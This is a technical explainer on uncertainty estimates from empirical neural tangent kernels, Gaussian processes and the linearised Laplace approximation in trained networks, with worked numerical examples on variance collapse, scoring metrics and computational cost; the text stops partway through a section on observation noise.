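# Uncertainty from neural tangent kernels and Gaussian processes in trained networks, and when the variance collapses

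## What is predictive variance, and what does it mean for it to collapse?

A neural network trained for regression predicts a number from an input, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's state of the atmosphere. The number alone doesn't indicate how far to trust it, or whether the input resembles thousands of training examples or none. Predictive variance is the spread a model assigns to its prediction at a particular input, which helps show how reliable the prediction is. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, has the same units as the prediction and sets the length of an error bar.

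One family of methods computes the variance after training, without changing the network's weights. These methods compare the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of known inputs (the training data or a separate calibration set) and assign a low variance when the match is close. Ideally, the variance is low for inputs from the same distribution as the known ones and high for other inputs. "Variance collapse" loosely refers to several ways this can fail, some of which are much easier to fix than others.

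### Noise and missing knowledge

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, as they would for the coin. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but no amount of study would settle the next toss of a fair coin. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, while uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, or noise. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, gives a test for epistemic uncertainty. Anyone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes at an input would have none there, even if several outcomes remained possible.

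It is roughly true, as textbooks often say, that more data remove the epistemic part and leave the noise, but there are two qualifications. First, what counts as noise depends on what one measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Second, more data of the same kind may not help, just as a million more records of calm summer days do little to improve a hurricane forecast. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the outcome depends on one hidden bit. No amount of data from the distribution in which the model operates reveals the bit, but a single observation obtained another way does.

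Researchers disagree about what a measure of epistemic uncertainty should capture. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction, finds some definitions based on disagreement among the models that remain plausible, some based on the number of such models, and some based on how well the training data support the prediction. If only two models remain and they contradict each other completely, a measure of disagreement is at its maximum, while a count of models is close to its minimum. Variances computed from a kernel are closest to the definitions based on support from the data, because they depend on where the data lie.

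### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number that measures their similarity. A standard example is the radial basis function kernel, a² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²). It equals a² when the inputs are identical, about 0.61a² when they are a distance ℓ apart, and about 0.01a² when they are 3ℓ apart.

A Gaussian process (GP) uses these similarities to define a probability distribution over functions. The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook defines a GP as a collection of random variables in which any finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function, one for each input x, and the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. Two inputs with a high kernel value tend to have similar function values. The variance of f(x) before any data are observed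 is k(x, x), called the prior variance.

The chapter suggests picturing the effect of data as drawing functions at random from the prior and rejecting those that disagree with the observations. The remaining functions lie close together near the observed points and spread out farther away. The predictive variance at an input is the variance of these functions' values there. In practice, a closed-form formula gives the same result without sampling.

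The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* works through an example with a single observation in its *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and we observe f(x₁) = 1.2 without noise. At a nearby input x whose kernel value with x₁ is 0.9, the prediction becomes 1.08 and the variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. At a closer input, with a kernel value of 0.95, the prediction is 1.14 and the variance is about 0.10. Where the kernel value is zero, the observation provides no information and the variance stays at 1. The correction is the amount that the data subtract from the prior variance, which is 0.81 in the first calculation.

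The observed value of 1.2 affects the prediction but not the variance. In general, as *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (2019) notes, the covariance after conditioning is independent of the observed values. For a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance therefore depends on where the observations are, not on how accurate the model's predictions were there. The variance will be low at a familiar input even if the network is badly wrong about it.

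Real measurements are noisy, which changes the calculation in two ways. First, a noisy observation reduces the variance less. With a noise variance of 0.5, the observation at kernel value 0.9 would lower the variance only to 0.46. Second, the variance of the next measurement is the variance of the underlying function plus the noise variance.

### Feature vectors, eigenvalues and effective rank

The radial basis function kernel compares raw inputs, which works poorly for photographs or weather maps because two of them can differ at nearly every point and still show the same thing. Kernels taken from a trained network compare feature vectors instead. The feature vector φ(x) of an input x contains either the activations of the network's last hidden layer or the gradients of its output with respect to its parameters. The kernel is the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), so it is large when two feature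 vectors are long and point in similar directions. The prior variance at x is φ(x)·φ(x), the squared length of the feature vector, so inputs with longer feature vectors start with more variance.

Each known input can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its features. With five features, the points form a cloud in five dimensions. The cloud might be long in two directions and almost flat in the other three, like a sheet of paper. If we measure positions from the centre of the cloud, each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which is the sum of the points' squared coordinates along it. These eigenvalues also describe the kernel. If the feature vectors form the rows of a matrix Φ, the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ contains the kernel value of every pair of inputs. Grosse (2021) shows in *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization* that the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix are the squared singular values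 of Φ. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the spectrum.

Suppose the sheet-like cloud has eigenvalues 60, 38, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 100. Its rank is five, since no eigenvalue is zero, but the first two directions account for 98% of the total. The effective rank reflects this concentration. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of leading eigenvalues whose sum reaches a chosen share of the total. The cloud's effective rank is 2 with a share of 95% and 3 with a share of 99%, so an effective rank is hard to interpret without its threshold.

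The data determine the function well along the directions in which the cloud is long, so a new point that lies within the cloud keeps little of its prior variance. A new point that lies away from the cloud in a flat direction has a component along which the known inputs barely differ. If the eigenvalues for the flat directions are small compared with the noise variance, that component keeps most of its share of the prior variance. The flat directions add almost nothing to the sum of the eigenvalues, but they are the ones that distinguish this kind of unfamiliar input from the known inputs.

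### How to score a variance

Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals. For Gaussian errors, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the prediction and should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. Miñoza and colleagues accept coverage between 85% and 95%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold at almost every individual input. For example, intervals that contain the outcome on all of 90 calm days but miss it on all of 10 stormy days have 90% marginal coverage but not 90% conditional coverage.

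Spearman correlation measures whether larger variances go with larger errors. It compares two rankings of the inputs, one by absolute error and one by σ. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of input i, the correlation for N inputs without ties is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)). It is 1 if the two orders agree, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Even ideal variances usually score below 1, because each error is a single random draw, and a prediction with a large σ can be accurate by chance. Miñoza and colleagues treat values above 0.3 as adequate.

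The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the σ values across inputs, divided by their mean. By the same authors' rule of thumb, a value above 0.3 means that the error bars differ substantially from input to input, and a value below 0.1 means that they are nearly uniform. The coefficient does not depend on which inputs have the larger error bars, so randomly shuffling the error bars among the inputs would leave it unchanged.

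The usual measure of how well variance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. If the familiar inputs have variances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.5, the unfamiliar input has the higher variance in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means that familiar inputs tend to have the higher variance. Computing the AUROC requires a set of inputs of each type but no true outcomes. It can disagree with the Spearman correlation, since a familiar input with noisy outcomes may produce a large error.

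### Three meanings of collapse

"Variance collapse" can refer to three changes, which can occur separately. In shrinkage, the variance becomes small everywhere. In loss of contrast, it becomes nearly equal everywhere. In loss of ranking, it is no longer higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and consider one familiar and one unfamiliar input.

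| What has gone wrong | Variance, familiar input | Variance, unfamiliar input | Coefficient of variation of σ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage only | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.74 | correct |
| Loss of contrast only | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.003 | correct |
| Loss of ranking only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | reversed |

Variances of 0.002 and 0.09 are both small, but one is 45 times the other, so a threshold between them easily separates the two inputs. Variances of 0.90 and 0.91 have hardly shrunk, but they are nearly equal, so a slight error in either estimate could swap their order. If the two variances became exactly equal, they would no longer rank the inputs, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

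Miñoza and colleagues, who applied a kernel variance to weather models, use "variance collapse" to mean that the variance tends to zero and, as a result, can no longer be used to tell tropical cyclones from routine conditions. Shrinkage alone does not imply this loss of discrimination, which needs a separate argument, because variances can all tend to zero while their ratios stay the same.

Shrinkage on its own is also the easiest of the three to fix. Multiplying every variance by 100 turns the pair 0.002 and 0.09 into 0.2 and 9. Every interval becomes ten times as wide, so coverage can only rise or stay the same. The order of the inputs does not change, so neither do the AUROC and the Spearman correlation, as Miñoza and colleagues point out for the latter. The coefficient of variation is also unchanged, because the mean of the σ values and their spread grow by the same factor. Miñoza and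 colleagues use such a constant to bring intervals that cover perhaps 50% of outcomes up to the intended 90%. Rescaling fails to fix shrinkage only if the variances are exactly zero. But it cannot restore contrast or ranking, so good coverage after rescaling is not evidence that either is intact.

Adding a constant has a different effect, and the noise variance is often such a constant. Adding a noise variance of 1 to 0.002 and 0.09 gives 1.002 and 1.09. The unfamiliar input still ranks higher, but the coefficient of variation drops from 0.74 to 0.02, so the total variance shows little contrast between inputs even though the epistemic part has not changed.

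## How does a trained network yield a variance without retraining?

Training produces a single set of weights, but other sets close to it usually fit the data almost as well. Networks with these weights would make nearly the same prediction at inputs where the data constrain it tightly, and widely different predictions elsewhere. The spread of their predictions at an input therefore measures epistemic uncertainty there. A network with millions of weights has far too many of these nearby sets to try one by one, but the spread has a closed-form expression if we approximate the network as a linear function of small changes in its weights and give those changes a Gaussian distribution.

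### A linear model around the trained weights

Let θ* be the trained weights and f(x; θ*) the network's output at input x. If the weights change by a small amount u, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the linearised model

f_lin(x; u) = f(x; θ*) + φ(x)·u

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ*. Each entry of φ(x) is the rate at which the output at x changes with one weight.

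For example, a network with one hidden unit computes f(x) = a·max(0, wx), with trained weights a = 2 and w = 1. At x = 3 the hidden activation is 3 and the output is 6. The output rises by 3 per unit of a and by 6 per unit of w, so φ(3) = (3, 6). If both weights grow by 0.1, the linearised output is 6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 6.9, close to the actual output of 6.93. If both grow by 1, the linearised output is 15 and the actual output is 18, so the approximation is good only near the trained weights θ*.

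Immer, Korzepa and Bauer note in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) that the model is linear in the weights but not in the inputs. The features φ(x) can be as complicated a function of x as the network itself.

### From weight changes to a Gaussian process

Suppose the entries of u are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A weighted sum of these variables is Gaussian, so the linearised outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. By definition, the linearised network is therefore a GP. Its mean at x is the network's output, f(x; θ*), because the weight changes have mean zero. The covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is φ(x)·φ(x′), the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). In the small network, the features at inputs 3 and 1 are (3, 6) and (1, 2), so their covariance is 3·1 + 6·2 = 15. The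 prior variance at input 3 is 3² + 6² = 45.

This derivation needs only a gradient at the trained weights, so the network does not have to be wide, even though the neural tangent kernel comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks.

The same steps work if we hold all the weights fixed except those in the last layer. The output of a typical regression network is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a bias, so its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights and bias is the vector of those activations with a 1 appended for the bias (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026, *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*). The last-layer kernel is the inner product of these vectors for two inputs. Methods that give a Gaussian distribution to only the last layer's weights are called Bayesian last layers.

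The eNTK is the sum of the last-layer kernel and the contributions of all earlier layers. In the small network, the last layer contributes 9 to the prior variance of 45 at input 3, and the earlier weight contributes 36. Varying only the last-layer weight a omits the larger contribution here, but it also removes the Taylor error, because the output is exactly linear in a. For example, changing a from 2 to 3 gives an output of 9 in both the network and the linearised model.

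In a network with several outputs, such as temperature and wind speed, each output has its own last-layer weights, but all of them multiply the same activations. If every output has the same prior and noise variance, the last-layer variance at a given input is identical for all of them, and any difference has to come from separate noise levels or scaling factors. With the full eNTK, the variances can differ without these adjustments because the gradients with respect to earlier weights differ between outputs.

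### Three formulas for the same variance

Suppose we have n known inputs with d features each, and let Φ be the n × d matrix whose rows are their feature vectors. For the full eNTK, d is the number of parameters in the network, and for the last-layer kernel it is the number of activations (plus one for the bias). Let s² be the noise variance and I the identity matrix. The standard GP formula gives the variance in function space, in terms of kernel values between pairs of inputs:

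v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x) − φ(x)ᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + s²I)⁻¹Φφ(x)

The first term is the prior variance and the second is the correction. The matrix to invert is n × n.

We can also work with the weights directly. Before any data, the precision of u (the inverse of its covariance) is I. A measurement with noise variance s² at an input with features φ adds φφᵀ/s² to it, so after n measurements the precision is I + ΦᵀΦ/s². The linearised output at x varies by φ(x)·u, and its variance in weight space is

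v(x) = s² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + s²I)⁻¹φ(x)

Here the matrix to invert is d × d. *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026), a paper on networks that predict molecular energies and forces, shows the algebra that connects the two forms. With F = ΦᵀΦ, the matrix Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + s²I)⁻¹Φ in the correction equals F(F + s²I)⁻¹. Subtracting it from the identity leaves s²(F + s²I)⁻¹.

As a check, take a single known input with features (3, 0) and s² = 1. In function space, the matrix to invert is 1×1, with entry 9 + 1 = 10. In weight space, it is ΦᵀΦ + s²I, which is diagonal with entries 10 and 1.

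| Features of the new input | Function space | Weight space | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 − 3²/10 | 1²/10 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 − 0²/10 | 1²/1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 − 6²/10 | 2²/10 + 1²/1 | 1.4 |

The variance falls by 90% from its prior value at (1, 0), which points in the same direction as the known input, and stays the same at (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the known input.

In this example the weight-space matrix is diagonal, so each direction contributes separately. We can always arrange this by using the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ as coordinate axes. If λ_j is the eigenvalue for direction j and c_j is the component of φ(x) along it, the spectral form is

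v(x) = Σ_j c_j² s²/(λ_j + s²)

The sum runs over all d directions, including those with an eigenvalue of zero, where the factor s²/(λ_j + s²) is 1 and the prior variance is not reduced. Leaving those directions out would make the variance too small. Miñoza and colleagues write the same quantity as the prior variance minus Σ_j c_j² λ_j/(λ_j + s²), where directions with a zero eigenvalue add nothing to the subtracted sum. They also add the noise variance and stop the sum after the largest k eigenvalues, which changes the result.

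### A distance that gives most weight to the flat directions

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a cloud of data, in units of the cloud's spread. A point one metre away is near if the cloud extends ten metres in that direction, but far if it extends only ten centimetres. In the notation above, the squared distance is proportional to Σ_j c_j²/λ_j. The variance has the same form, but with s² added to each denominator and the whole sum multiplied by s², so Ananth and Yue describe it as a regularised squared Mahalanobis norm. The s² in the denominator limits each direction's contribution to at most c_j², however small its eigenvalue.

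The table below shows the fraction of the prior variance that remains in each direction of the sheet-like cloud, with eigenvalues 60, 38, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, for three noise variances.

| Eigenvalue | s² = 0.01 | s² = 1 | s² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0002 | 0.016 | 0.63 |
| 38 | 0.0003 | 0.026 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.63 | 0.994 |
| 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.71 | 0.996 |

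When s² = 1, a new input with a component of 1 in every direction has a variance of about 1.88, and the three flat directions account for 98% of it.

The choice of s² matters as much as the spectrum. With s² = 100, the flattest direction keeps only 1.6 times as much of its prior variance as the longest one, so the variance has little contrast. With s² = 0.01, the ratio is about 146, but every entry is small. Rescaling can correct this because the contrast remains.

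Ananth and Yue show that as the noise s² goes to zero, the variance approaches the squared distance from φ(x) to the subspace spanned by the known feature vectors. For the single known input (3, 0), the limit is 0 for any input along the first axis and 1 for (0, 1). For the sheet-like cloud, the known inputs span all five dimensions, so the limit is zero everywhere. The ratios between variances disappear only when s² is exactly zero.

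How we prepare the features also determines the point from which we measure the distance. With raw feature vectors, that point is the origin. Miñoza and colleagues first subtract the mean of the calibration features, so the prior variance becomes the squared distance from that mean.

### The linearised Laplace approximation

A prior centred on the trained weights may look suspicious because those weights already depend on the data. The Laplace approximation leads to the same variance without such a prior. It replaces a complicated probability distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The method dates from the eighteenth century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reviews its use with modern networks.

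Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. If the noise is Gaussian and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, minimising the squared error plus this penalty maximises the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data. Training has therefore already found a peak θ* of the posterior. Near θ* the loss is roughly quadratic, so the posterior is roughly Gaussian. The covariance of this Gaussian approximation is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, so the variance is small in directions where the loss curves steeply.

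In regression, each training example contributes φφᵀ/s² to the Hessian, plus its residual (the prediction minus the observed outcome) times the network's second derivatives, divided by s². The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation drops the residual term. This is exact if the network fits every example perfectly or is linear in its weights. A whole network rarely meets either condition, but the linearised model is linear by construction. Immer and colleagues therefore treat Gauss-Newton as a switch to the linearised model rather than as a shortcut for computing a Hessian. Without the residual term, the Hessian for a prior variance of 1 is ΦᵀΦ/s² + I, which is the precision of u derived above.

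*Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Abedi and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result for networks of finite width. The Laplace approximation with Gauss-Newton equals the exact posterior of a linear model whose features are the network's gradients, and the matching GP's kernel is the neural tangent kernel at the trained weights. Gauss-Newton drops the Hessian term that contains the network's second derivatives, but for the last layer alone these are zero, so the Hessian is unchanged.

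The two derivations give the same variance but different means. With a prior centred on θ*, conditioning on the observed outcomes moves the mean away from the network's output. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, give the posterior mean as the network's output plus a kernel-weighted combination of the training residuals. This second term is zero if the network fits the data perfectly. With the Laplace prior centred on zero, the gradients from the data fit and the weight decay cancel at θ*, so the posterior mean is exactly the network's output. In practice training stops near a minimum rather than at one, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, like most users of the method, keep the network's prediction and attach the variance to it.

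A prior variance γ² other than 1 multiplies the whole variance by γ² and replaces s² inside the formula with s²/γ². The ranking of inputs by variance depends only on the ratio s²/γ². Daxberger and colleagues report that it typically helps to tune γ² after training, either on validation data or by maximising the marginal likelihood (the probability of the training data under the model). Strictly speaking, this tuning breaks the derivation, because θ* is the peak only for the weight decay used in training.

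The linearisation helps the method predict accurately, as well as saving computation. Immer and colleagues compared the original network with the linearised model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, drawing weights for both from the same Gaussian. The original network classified 22% of test images correctly and the linearised model 81%, about the same as the trained network by itself. The Gaussian extends to weights that the true posterior rules out, and in a two-parameter example from the paper, some of the draws reverse the slope of the fitted curve. The original network can behave almost arbitrarily at such weights, whereas the linearised model extrapolates linearly from the network's behaviour near θ*.

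### What changes for classification

A classification network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. It has no Gaussian measurement noise, so the inverse curvature of the log-likelihood at each training example takes the place of s². With two classes, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. The effective noise, 1/(p(1 − p)), is therefore 4 when p = 0.5 and about 101 when p = 0.99.

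Suppose the known input with features (3, 0) is now a training example in a two-class problem. The logit's variance at (1, 0) is 0.31 if the network gives the example a probability of 0.5, but 0.92 if it gives 0.99. Changing the logit of a confidently classified example barely alters its likelihood, so the example constrains the weights only slightly. About 25 examples at p = 0.99 constrain them as much as one at p = 0.5.

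The remaining step is to turn a Gaussian over logits into a class probability. One method draws logits at random from the Gaussian and averages the resulting probabilities. The probit approximation needs less computation. For two classes, it divides the mean logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the logit, before converting it to a probability. A mean logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when v = 0 and 0.79 when v = 10. A high variance moves the probability towards one half but never changes which class is more likely. Daxberger and colleagues found this approximation the best compromise between quality and computation for the last layer.

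Making probabilities less extreme does not necessarily help separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Daxberger and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several sets of unfamiliar images. The default last-layer method lowered the average confidence on those images from 76% to 69%, but the AUROC, with confidence as the score, went from 0.921 to 0.922, well within the variation between runs. Confidence reflects both ambiguity between classes and epistemic uncertainty, so this result does not directly test the logit variance v(x).

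### The procedure

For a last-layer kernel in regression, the whole method takes five steps.

1. Run the trained network on the n known inputs and record the last hidden layer's activations. Append a 1 to each vector or subtract the mean vector.
2. Accumulate the d × d Gram matrix ΦᵀΦ by adding φφᵀ for each input. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the n × n matrix ΦΦᵀ. The individual feature vectors can then go.
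3. Choose s² and compute the Cholesky factor of ΦᵀΦ + s²I, a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = ΦᵀΦ + s²I.
4. For a new input, compute φ(x), solve Lz = φ(x) for z, and return v(x) = s²‖z‖².
5. Add s² if the interval is for the next measurement rather than the underlying function, and rescale if coverage is off.

An eigendecomposition of ΦᵀΦ can replace the Cholesky factor in step 3. It shows how much each direction contributes and lets us change s² without factorising again. Both methods are numerically safer than subtracting the correction from the prior variance. If the prior variance is 1,000,000 and the result should be 0.01, the subtraction needs eight or more correct digits, but single-precision arithmetic provides only about seven.

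The known inputs in step 1 can be the training data or a separate calibration set. The Laplace derivation justifies only the training data, because it uses the Hessian of the training loss. With a calibration set, the variance measures how well that set covers the new input's features, which may be more relevant if the network was trained on far more varied data than it now receives.

Large models sometimes need an extra step to obtain a feature vector of manageable size. The weather models that Miñoza and colleagues studied produce activations on a spatial grid. The method reduces each channel to six statistics (the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and two quartiles), so the vector has the same length at any resolution. Because the vector summarises the activations, it is no longer the exact gradient of any one output, and the kernel is related to, but not equal to, the last layer's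 share of the eNTK.

Daxberger and colleagues released a PyTorch library for the Laplace version, and *laplax* (2025) provides one for JAX.

### Time and memory

The table compares the computational requirements for a network with P parameters, one output and d last-layer features. It omits constant factors and the resources needed to run the network.

| Uncertain weights | Form | Preparation time | Memory for the matrix | Time per new input |
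|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Function space | n³ + n²P | n² | nP + n² |
| All | Weight space | nP² + P³ | P² | P² |
| Last layer | Weight space | nd² + d³ | d² | d² |

For a network with ten million parameters, 512 last-layer features and 50,000 known inputs, the function-space matrix takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and keeping all the gradients would require another 2 terabytes. The weight-space matrix would take up 400 terabytes for the full network, but takes up only one megabyte for the last layer. Using the last-layer matrix takes about 260,000 multiplications per input, far fewer than the forward pass that produces the prediction. Daxberger and colleagues likewise found that the last-layer version added negligible computation to that of a single network, while ensembles and two other Bayesian methods needed two to five times as much as a single network.

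Several approximations make the full eNTK computationally feasible. In function space, Immer and colleagues use only a subset of the training data. As few as 50 points improved on the plain network, and more points always helped. But using fewer data makes the correction too small and the variance too large, so they also divide the prior variance by roughly n over the subset size. In weight space, keeping only the diagonal of ΦᵀΦ reduces computation but ignores how weights interact. Daxberger and colleagues found that this performed significantly worse than an approximation that retains interactions within each layer.

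Ananth and Yue instead multiply every gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter vector. They prove that the length required depends on Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + s²), a count of the directions that the data determine well, and not on the number of parameters. For the sheet-like cloud with s² = 1, this sum is about 3.1. The guarantee limits the error to a small fraction ε of s² + v(x), which is tight for inputs with high variance but loose for very familiar ones. With ε = 0.1, s² = 1 and a true variance of 0.01, the permitted error is about ten times the variance.

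Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues approximate the gradients of the earlier layers as a linear function of the last layer's activations, so the matrix to invert stays as small as for the last layer alone. They prove that the variance is never lower than that of a standard Bayesian last layer.

### Why the labels do not enter

None of the three regression formulas contains an observed outcome, so a trained network's variance, like that of any GP with a fixed kernel and noise level, cannot reveal a poor fit.

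Labels influence the variance indirectly, because the network learned its features from them and we may use them to choose s² or a scaling factor. But s² and the scaling factor are the same for all inputs, so neither can single out the region where the errors are large. In classification, the effective noise varies between examples, but it depends on the predicted probabilities, not on whether the predictions were right.

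Linearisation removes the labels from the full network's variance. In the exact Hessian, the labels appear only in the residual term, which Gauss-Newton drops. A variant called the empirical Fisher brings them back by weighting each known input by its squared residual. This lowers the variance near inputs that the network fits badly, where one might hope for a higher variance. For the single known input with features (3, 0) and s² = 1, a residual of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.92 at (1, 0), while a residual of 10 gives 0.001. Daxberger and colleagues nevertheless found that this variant detected unfamiliar inputs better than Gauss-Newton, which tended to do better on familiar ones.

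For Ananth and Yue, independence from the labels is an advantage. Each label in their application is an expensive quantum-chemical calculation, and they want to choose a batch of molecular configurations before running any of them. After selecting an input x′, they update the variance everywhere with the formula

v_new(x) = v(x) − v(x, x′)² / (s² + v(x′))

where v(x, x′) is the current covariance between the two outputs. In the example with one known input, selecting (0, 1) lowers its variance from 1 to 1 − 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, whatever the calculation later shows. Near-duplicates of a selected configuration lose variance too, so the batch contains less redundancy. The features stay fixed while the batch is being chosen, and retraining on the new labels changes them.

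A variance computed without labels can still be informative about errors. On held-out configurations from rMD17, a set of simulated small molecules, the average Spearman correlation between the variance and the error in the predicted forces was 0.68. Such a correlation can arise when errors grow with distance from the training data.

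## Why should a kernel's variance describe a real trained network?

The formulas above give the exact variance of a linear model with Gaussian weights. A trained network is not such a model, so we need a further argument to treat this variance as the network's own uncertainty, and researchers have offered two. The first is that very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave exactly like kernel regression, so a GP describes all the networks that training could have produced from different random starting weights. The second concerns only the network at hand, and holds only if the other weights consistent with the data lie close to the trained ones. Most of the published evidence against neural tangent kernel theory applies only to the first argument.

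### Infinitely wide networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, and its output is a weighted sum over the units of the last hidden layer. As the number of units grows, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian, so a random wide network is a draw from a GP. The GP's kernel K, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, is the infinite-width limit of the last-layer kernel. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) lists extensions of this result to convolutional and recurrent networks, self-attention and batch normalisation.

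With squared error, a small gradient step on one training example xᵢ moves the weights along φ(xᵢ), in proportion to the error there. The output at another input x changes in proportion to that error times φ(x)·φ(xᵢ), which is the tangent kernel. This is true of any network, but the feature vectors usually change as the weights move, whereas in a very wide network they hardly change. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total distance the weights travel stays bounded as the width grows, while the gradients change by roughly one over the square root of the width. In the limit, the tangent kernel Θ stays fixed throughout training and is the same for every random start. This is called the lazy regime.

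Let f₀ be the network's output before training, X the training inputs and y their outcomes. A network trained to convergence then computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + q(x)(y − f₀(X)), with q(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹

The row vector q(x) determines how much the initial error at each training input changes the output at x.

### Why an ordinary ensemble is not a posterior

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts, and the variance of their predictions serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the formula above, q(x)y is the same for every member, and only f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X) differs. Since f₀ has covariance K, the variance of an infinite ensemble is

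K(x, x) − 2q(x)K(X, x) + q(x)K(X, X)q(x)ᵀ

The starting functions vary according to the kernel K, and training corrects them according to a second kernel, Θ. A Bayesian posterior uses one kernel for both, so the ensemble variance is not the posterior variance of any GP unless K and Θ are proportional, which in general they are not.

Suppose there is one training input x₁, and K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.5 between x and x₁. If the earlier layers add 1 and 0.1 to these values, the tangent kernel Θ is 2 and 0.6 for the same pairs, so q(x) = 0.6/2 = 0.3.

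| What is trained | Calculation | Variance at x |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 1 − 0.5² | 0.75 |
| All layers, ordinary ensemble | 1 − 2(0.3)(0.5) + 0.3² | 0.79 |
| All layers, modified ensemble | 2 − 0.6²/2 | 1.82 |

The first row is the exact posterior for the kernel K. The ordinary ensemble has a slightly higher variance because it subtracts 0.3 times the starting value at x₁, whereas subtracting 0.5 times that value would minimize the variance. The third row is the exact posterior for Θ. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) proves that the three variances always come in this order, although they can be equal.

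He and colleagues also designed the modification in the third row. It adds the part of the prior variance from the earlier layers, which the starting functions lack. Each member receives an extra function δ(x) = φ(x)·u, where φ(x) is the gradient at that member's starting weights and u is a second random draw of weights with the last layer's entries set to zero. Training never changes δ. The sum f₀ + δ has covariance Θ, so each trained member is a draw from the posterior for Θ, and the ensemble's variance is given by the function-space formula v(x) with the infinite-width kernel.

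This gives the kernel variance a concrete meaning, at least in the limit. The full tangent kernel describes the spread of modified ensembles, and the last-layer kernel describes the spread of networks in which only the last layer was trained. Neither describes the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble.

He and colleagues checked the construction on 20 points in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the modified ensemble matched the exact variance, and the others were overconfident away from the data. On flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights soon after the training period and better on later ones. With handwritten digits as the familiar inputs and letters in various fonts as the unfamiliar ones, the modified ensembles had over 15% lower error among predictions with confidence above 0.6, but their error on digits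 alone was about 0.2% higher. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar inputs, the same comparison showed no clear difference.

### Adding observation noise

The limit described so far fits every outcome exactly, which is inappropriate if the measurements are noisy. A remedy is to add the penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the squared-error loss (with its own factor of ½), where θ₀ is the vector of starting weights. The trained output then has the same form as before, but with

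q(x) = Θ(x, X)(Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹

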